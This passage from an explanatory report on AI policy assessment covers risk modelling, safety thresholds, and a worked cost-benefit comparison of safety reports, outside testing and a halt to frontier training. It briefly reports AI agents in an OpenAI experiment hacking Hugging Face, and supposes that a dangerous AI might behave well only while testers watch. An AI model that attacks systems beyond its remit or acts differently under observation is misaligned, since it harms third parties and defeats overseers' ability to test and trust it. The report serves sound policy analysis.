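That last fact is also a reason not to wait. NTIA acknowledged that restrictions work best before an open model acquires a dangerous capability. It therefore wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. If the runway is 12 months, and the government needs 4 months to test the closed model and 10 to pass a rule, the rule will come 2 months too late. Monitoring preserves the option of restricting open weights only if the government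 can act within the runway.

An appendix to the report comes closer to what the 2009 committee wanted. It deals with the risk that AI will help someone in the United States make a weapon, and uses two indicators: how much training the person would still need, and how hard the materials are to get. For each combination, NTIA lists the measures officials should consider. The options are doing nothing, restricting some AI models, restricting the materials, and controlling how customers adapt closed models.

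If making the weapon still requires a doctorate and materials from heavily regulated suppliers, NTIA suggests doing nothing. If someone with a master's degree could make it from materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, NTIA suggests that officials consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could make it but the materials are already heavily regulated, restricting the models is the only option left.

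The boundaries in this grid work like switching points, so an assessor who used it would know exactly which findings could change the decision. One of the remedies has nothing to do with AI policy. NTIA offered the grid as a template and didn't calculate the boundaries from costs or expected harm. For most of the more dangerous combinations, the grid also lists two or three measures without giving officials a way to choose between them.

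In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the report. That July, his administration's AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models and called for government testing of frontier models for national security threats. The plan combined parts of the second and third approaches.

### Tracing a risk from cause to harm

To estimate what a policy would change, analysts need to know how the harm comes about. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modeling as laying out the steps from a source of danger to the harm, then estimating how likely each step is and how bad the result would be.

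*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares two leading ways of doing this. In scenario-based estimation, analysts choose a typical attack, use past records to estimate the harm it causes without AI, and then ask experts how much an AI model would change each step of the attack. The experts base their answers partly on the model's scores on standard tests.

The table shows a simple version with invented numbers, for criminals who lock hospitals' computer records and demand a ransom:

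| Step | Without AI | With AI | A policy that acts on this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups attacking hospitals | 100 | 150 | AI companies must check who their customers are |
| Attacks per group each year | 2 | 2 | AI companies must detect misuse and close accounts |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% | Models must refuse to help with break-ins |
| Chance of then reaching and locking the records | 25% | 25% | Hospitals must divide their networks into sealed sections |
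| Damage from each successful attack | $4 million | $4 million | Hospitals must keep separate backups |

Without AI, there are 100 × 2 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 10 successful attacks a year, which do $40 million of damage. With AI, there are 22.5 attacks and $90 million of damage, so AI adds $50 million.

If customer checks kept out the 50 new groups, damage would fall by $30 million, from $90 million to $60 million. If sealed sections cut the chance of locking the records from 25 to 10 percent, damage would fall by $54 million, to $36 million. That $54 million reduction is more than all the damage AI adds, because sealed sections also stop attacks that would have succeeded without AI. Analysts who studied only the AI model's contribution could therefore miss the better policy. Together the two measures would save $66 million, less than the sum of their separate benefits, so analysts have to assess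 a package as a separate option.

Analysts give each number a range. A computer then picks values from the ranges thousands of times and calculates how the total varies.

The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Its main advantage is that it can show one cause affecting several steps. For example, attackers might have an even chance of obtaining a very capable model, which would raise their chance of success from one in ten to one in two both at getting into a network and at locking the records.

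Each step therefore succeeds 30 percent of the time on average. An analyst who treated the steps as unrelated would multiply 0.3 by 0.3 and conclude that 9 percent of attacks succeed. The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 13 percent, because attackers with the capable model are better at both steps. A policy that kept the model away from attackers would reduce the success rate to 1 percent. The analyst would put the benefit at 8 percentage points instead of 12.

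Simpler risk models can still show where policies take effect. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, breaks each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, these are an AI model with knowledge of how to make one, the release of the weapon, and mass deaths. Chin also matches measures to kinds of risk, such as customer checks and stronger security for deliberate misuse, and investigations of AI incidents for accidents. This helps analysts list options, but it doesn't estimate what each would achieve.

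### Why the models are hard to use for choosing policies

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They concluded that methods of assessing AI risk can't yet support quantitative estimates of how well safety measures work. Some of the obstacles they describe especially affect policy comparisons.

The first is a shortage of data on the steps that policies would change. Tests show whether an AI model can do something, but not how often criminals will use it or whether they will succeed. Records of cyberattacks usually don't include whether the attackers used AI. As more attackers use it, analysts will also find it harder to estimate what would have happened without it, and they need that estimate to calculate how much AI adds.

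Attackers and defenders also adapt, but most risk models describe a single moment. In the hospital example, customer checks save $30 million only if the 50 excluded groups give up. If 40 of them switch to an equally good open model, the saving falls to $6 million. Analysts could add switching to the risk model, but they would then need to estimate how many groups would switch. Regulators faced the same problem of substitutes when factories replaced methylene chloride with 1-bromopropane.

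Adding detail seldom solves these problems. A risk model with 5 uncertain numbers has 10 pairs that might be related, and a model with 10 uncertain numbers has 45 such pairs. Most modellers assume the numbers are unrelated, which the workshop's participants thought was rarely justified. Researchers can at least test individual steps, for instance by running experiments that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers.

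Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about rankings. Two risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank three policies in the same order. That may be enough for an official with a fixed budget. The workshop's participants also pointed out that most risk models cover only a few scenarios and so give a minimum estimate of the danger. Such estimates may be good enough for choosing among safety measures, but they can't show that a system is safe.

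Rankings can still mislead if the missing scenarios favour one of the policies. For example, a risk model that covers only ransom attacks on hospitals would rank a halt to frontier development poorly, because a halt would be a very expensive way to prevent those attacks. But supporters of a halt mainly want to prevent people from losing control of AI, which the model leaves out. Several models can agree on a wrong ranking if they all leave out the same scenario.

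Some methods assess AI systems without aiming to compare policies. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) describes one such method, based on a technique from nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors work through an AI system's abilities, trace how each could harm society, and record the results on a report card. Because the evidence is thin, they place each risk in a broad band, which might span a factor of ten. This is a sensible way to describe one system, but a policy that cut a risk from 8 percent to 4 percent would leave it in the band from 1 to 10 percent, so the report card would be the same with or without the policy.

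### Thresholds as ready-made decisions

AI companies and lawmakers have instead mostly tied risk assessments to decisions by setting thresholds. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed commitments on frontier safety, and companies have since published frameworks for keeping them. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If tests show that a model has that capability, the company must take an agreed action, such as tightening security or delaying release.

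The EU and California have built on this approach. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to model and estimate the most serious risks, set criteria for acceptable risk, and proceed with a model only if it meets those criteria. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code calls for "state of the art" estimation methods without defining them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. Jackson and colleagues summarize the law as covering risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

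Thresholds let assessors stop once they are confident which side a model falls on. Companies also commit themselves before they know the result, which makes it harder to invent an excuse afterwards. But anyone who knows the threshold also knows how far to shade an estimate to get the result they want. Jackson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants didn't want the same organization to both advise and audit a developer. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

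A threshold resembles a switching point, which analysts calculate from the costs and effects of the options, but a company or lawmaker can set a threshold without considering either. Suppose a rule requires action when a model has more than a 1 percent chance a year of causing a disaster. One model has a 0.9 percent chance, which a cheap filter would cut to 0.1 percent. Another has a 1.1 percent chance, which a year's delay would cut to 0.9 percent. The rule requires the delay but not the filter, although the filter would cost less and remove four times as much risk. The Toxic Substances Control Act has a similar weakness, because officials must decide whether a risk is unreasonable before they consider remedies.

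Many thresholds are also too vague to settle a decision. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons. Two honest assessors could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the help was meaningful.

The company frameworks, the Code and SB 53 also leave out most of what a government could do. They cover how a developer handles its own models, so the usual choices are to release a model, add safeguards, or hold it back. They don't compare these with stronger defences for hospitals, controls on weapons materials, or limits that bind every developer. Leaving out shared limits matters because a company that delays a model alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. The Delphi experts rated this kind of competition among the most serious risks, and a threshold that one company sets for itself does little to reduce it.

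### Choices in late 2026

By late 2026, the proposals under discussion included outside testing of frontier models, sharing information about AI incidents, and halting frontier development. These proposals would reduce risk in quite different ways, and none of the surveys, official comparisons or risk models described here compares all three.

Outside testing produces information, so its benefit depends on what happens after a bad result. If testers find that a model is dangerous but nobody can stop its release, the testing prevents very little harm. Proposals for testing therefore need to specify who can act on the findings. Outside testing is probably the easiest of the three proposals to study, because researchers can plant faults and measure how many the testers find.

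Incident sharing also works by informing later decisions. Jackson and colleagues recommend shared reporting systems and cite NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because airlines were reluctant to report problems directly to their regulator. They also want legal protection for people who report in good faith, and different levels of detail for different readers, because a full description of a new attack could help other attackers. Incident sharing can't provide warning of a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller incidents. But it is likely to be cheap, and it would supply some of the data analysts need to compare the other proposals.

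A halt would reduce risk directly, without anyone first having to find a fault. Its benefit depends on the total risk and on who takes part because, as with restrictions on open models, the danger remains if other countries carry on. A halt would also delay any benefits of the new models. The Delphi study mentions it as a possible response to a catastrophic risk that no milder measure can reduce. To justify a halt on those grounds, officials would first have to estimate how much risk the milder measures would leave.

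Governments can also combine these measures, for example by requiring outside testing and incident reports now and agreeing in advance on which findings would trigger a halt. Like the sealed hospital networks and customer checks, such a package needs its own estimate.

The no-intervention option has also changed. In 2021 the European Commission could compare its proposals with a baseline that had no AI-specific law. In late 2026 the baseline includes the AI Act, SB 53 and the companies' own frameworks. If developers already catch 70 percent of dangerous models before release, and a new rule requiring outside testing would catch half of the rest, the rule would stop another 15 percent of dangerous models. An analyst who left out the developers' own tests would put that figure at 50 percent.

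## A worked AI assessment built around a regulator's choice

Suppose a national regulator must choose one policy on frontier AI models for the next five years. The example uses invented costs, effects and harms, and has four options:

- *Present rules.* The regulator adds nothing.
- *Published safety reports.* Developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.
- *Required outside testing.* Independent testers examine each frontier model before release, and the regulator can block a model that fails.
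- *A halt to larger training runs.* Nobody may train a model with more computing power than the largest so far.

A catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the equivalent of a million deaths at $10 million each. Experts disagree about *q*, the probability of a catastrophe within five years under present rules. Each option removes a fixed share of the risk, whatever *q* is. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

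| Option | Cost | Share of risk removed | Net benefit if *q* = 2% | Net benefit if *q* = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety reports | 1 | 5% | 9 | 199 |
| Outside testing | 20 | 20% | 20 | 780 |
| Halt | 1,500 | 50% | −1,400 | 500 |

An option's net benefit is the share of the risk it removes, times *q*, times the harm, minus its cost. For outside testing at *q* = 2%, that is 0.2 × 0.02 × 10,000 − 20 = 20.

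As in the solvent case, the choice switches between two options where the extra harm prevented equals the extra cost:

switching point = extra cost ÷ (extra share of risk removed × harm)

- From present rules to safety reports: 1 ÷ (0.05 × 10,000) = 0.2%
- From safety reports to outside testing: 19 ÷ (0.15 × 10,000) = 1.27%
- From outside testing to a halt: 1,480 ÷ (0.30 × 10,000) = 49%

Outside testing is therefore the best option for any *q* between 1.27 and 49 percent. An expert who estimates 2 percent and another who estimates 40 percent should both recommend it. Even a very rough estimate may be enough. For example, nearly all of the 1 to 10 percent band used by Wisakanto and colleagues falls within this range.

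The expert who says 40 percent may still be unhappy with testing, because it would leave a 32 percent chance of catastrophe, and that is a good reason to look for options that aren't on the list. This expert's advice also depends heavily on the cost of a halt. If a halt cost $750 billion instead of $1,500 billion, it would be the best option for any expert whose estimate is above about 24 percent.

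### If the catastrophe is worse

Some people would put the harm of human extinction at $1,000 trillion, a hundred times the figure in the example. Because the formula divides by the harm, every switching point falls to a hundredth of its old value, and a halt becomes the best option above 0.49 percent.

The headline probability now affects the recommendation again. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts. If these were five-year figures, the median superforecaster would recommend testing and the median AI expert would recommend a halt.

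The value people place on the harm matters just as much. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people come to $80,000 trillion, and a halt would be the best option if *q* were above about 0.006 percent. But extinction is less likely than a disaster that kills a million people, so the regulator can't put the larger harm into the formula and keep the same *q*. Assessors would need to estimate the two probabilities separately.

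### If the policies work differently

If testing removed only 5 percent of the risk, nobody should choose it, because safety reports would remove as much for a twentieth of the cost. The regulator would then switch from reports to a halt when the estimated risk reached 1,499 ÷ (0.45 × 10,000), or about 33 percent. The expert who says 2 percent would recommend reports, and the one who says 40 percent would recommend a halt.

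The two experts therefore agree on testing only if both accept that it removes about 20 percent of the risk. Someone who puts *q* at 40 percent may well doubt that, for example because they expect a dangerous AI to behave well while testers are watching.

A halt might also be less effective than assumed in the table. If it drove development to countries with weaker safeguards and so raised the risk, it would never be the best option, however large *q* or the harm was. Even a smaller shift could rule it out. If a halt removed only 20 percent of the risk, testing would remove as much at a seventy-fifth of the cost. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies. When one slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way.

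Now suppose *q* is 2 percent, and testing is equally likely to remove 20 percent of the risk or 5 percent. On average it removes 12.5 percent, for a net benefit of $5 billion. Safety reports have a net benefit of $9 billion, so they are the best choice for now. If a study revealed the true effect of testing, the regulator would choose testing half the time, with a net benefit of $20 billion, and reports the other half, with a net benefit of $9 billion. The average is $14.5 billion, so the study is worth $5.5 billion before subtracting its cost.

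A study that gave the right answer 80 percent of the time would be worth $2.5 billion. One that was right less than about 63 percent of the time would be worth nothing, because the regulator would choose reports whatever the study found.

By contrast, if everyone already knew that testing removes 20 percent of the risk, research that narrowed the range for *q* from "2 to 40 percent" to "5 to 15 percent" would have no value for this decision, because the regulator would choose testing anyway.

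Safety reports might provide some of the missing evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. Suppose a year of reports showed how well testing works, and costs and benefits built up evenly over the five years. The regulator would then gain four fifths of the $5.5 billion, or $4.4 billion.

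### What outside testing costs

At *q* = 2%, testing that removes 20 percent of the risk is better than safety reports as long as it costs less than $31 billion. Real testing budgets are far smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had £66 million for 2025/26. The department that funds it planned to give it £60 million a year after that, through 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). The five-year total is £306 million, or about $400 million at $1.30 to the pound.

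Individual investigations are cheaper still. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI experiment hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that OpenAI supplied the credits. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings, so although the investigation cost little, the investigators' independence was limited.

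The cost of testing depends on what the testers want to know. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that 21,730 test runs on nine models cost $40,000, but the cost of running a single test varied by a factor of about ten thousand. For realistic hacking tests, evaluators may need to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK institute's warning that cheap tests may understate what a model can do.

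None of these costs comes close to $20 billion, but delays might. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the longest continuous access it gave any outside tester was two to three weeks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). If a testing rule delayed 40 releases over five years, and each delay cost the developer $500 million, the total would be $20 billion. Assessors should therefore probably study the delays more closely than the testers' fees. If there were no delays and testing cost only $2 billion, testing would be the best option from *q* = 0.1% to almost 50%, and safety reports would never be the best option.

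The $1 billion for safety reports may also be too high. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?* discusses a proposed federal rule that would have required AI developers to report to the government every quarter. Officials estimated that up to 15 companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year complying. At $100 an hour, that is $2.5 million over five years. Industry groups said the real burden would be much greater. But a lower figure would hardly affect the choice between reports and testing. Even if reports cost nothing, the switching point would rise only from 1.27 to 1.33 percent.

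### How much risk outside testing removes

The effect of testing matters more, and the evidence on it is much weaker. At *q* = 2% and a cost of $20 billion, testing has to remove more than 14.5 percent of the risk to be better than safety reports. At *q* = 40%, it has to remove only about 5.5 percent.

The UK institute's staff of about 100 have found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). To estimate how much this testing reduces risk, assessors would need to know how many of the gaps the developers would have missed, how many they then fixed, and how likely the rest were to cause a catastrophe. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, it is unresolved how far such decisions can rely on tests of a model's abilities.

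Experts generally expect testing to help. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 safety measures and four kinds of risk. Between 62 and 87 percent agreed that outside audits before release would reduce each risk. But an expert who expects a 5 percent reduction and one who expects 20 percent would both agree with that statement, and the regulator's choice depends on which of them is right. The survey also assumed that the law would require the audits and that competent people would carry them out.

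Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of a stronger policy in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The group judged that this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent, a relative reduction of 47 percent. If a $20 billion testing rule worked that well, a halt would not be the best option at any *q* in the original example. But Gan treats these figures as judgments, and much of the benefit may come from the cap.

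The effect also depends on what the testers are allowed to do. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small AI programs to audit other models. They varied how much of a model's inner workings the auditor could see, how many questions it could ask and how large the auditor was. Seeing inside the model mattered most for detecting whether a developer had faked its responses. The number of questions and the auditor's size mattered more for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently.

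In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of audit based on how much confidence people can place in the result. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as companies change their systems.

US states are taking quite different approaches to outside scrutiny. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditors will check whether a company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, rather than test its models. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a provision that would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, which is closer to the regulator's third option.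 *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version omits this provision and that the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

The timing of tests matters too. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal OpenAI model, so a law that required tests only before public release might not have covered that model.

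### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer could ask these questions about any assessment of AI policies. The second column gives the answers for the regulator's example, which would need a lot more work before anyone relied on it.

| Question | The regulator's example |
| --- | --- |
| Does the assessment state who is deciding, what they can choose and when? | Partly. It gives no deadline. |
| Does it describe what present rules already require? | No |
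| Could someone carry out each option as written? | No. It doesn't specify the testers' access or what counts as failing. |
| Does it define the catastrophe and the period, and use them for every option? | Yes, but only by the amount of harm |
| Does it trace how each option would prevent harm? | No. It assumes the share of risk removed. |
| Does it count new risks and risks that move elsewhere? | Only for the halt |
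| Does it give ranges, and the evidence and assumptions behind them? | It varies the main numbers but has no evidence for most of them. |
| Does it give the switching points and the risk that would remain? | Yes |
| Does it identify what further research could change the choice? | Yes, research on the effect of testing |
| Have independent experts checked the effects and the costs? | No |

Existing rules can change the answer. California's law on safety reports took effect in January 2026, and New York's will take effect in January 2027, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Suppose these laws already achieve four fifths of what the regulator's safety reports would. A national rule would then remove only 1 percent of the risk. If it still cost $1 billion, it would be worthwhile only above *q* = 1%, where testing would be better.

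Reviewers should be especially wary of an assessment that presents test scores as risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues point out that a score for a model's abilities is only one input to a risk estimate.

### Limits of the example

The example has only one decision-maker, but companies and other governments would respond to the regulator's choice. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Adding testing might not slow the race either, and some of the safety gained from testing could be lost if the race sped up for other reasons.

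The options are also fixed, and the regulator can choose only one. Suppose the regulator could combine them, and each measure removed its usual share of the risk the others left. Safety reports and testing together would cost $21 billion and remove 24 percent of the risk. Adding a halt would raise the cost to $1,521 billion and the share removed to 62 percent. The halt would then be worth adding if the risk were above about 39.5 percent, instead of 49 percent, so the expert who says 40 percent would narrowly recommend it.

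Finally, the example measures everything in money and treats a certain loss of $1,500 billion as equal to a 15 percent chance of losing $10 trillion. Many people would disagree. In the five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. If the regulator refused to accept more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, it would have to order the halt at *q* = 2%, because testing would leave a risk of 1.6 percent and a halt would leave 1 percent. It would have to do so even though the halt's cost exceeds its expected benefit by $1,400 billion.
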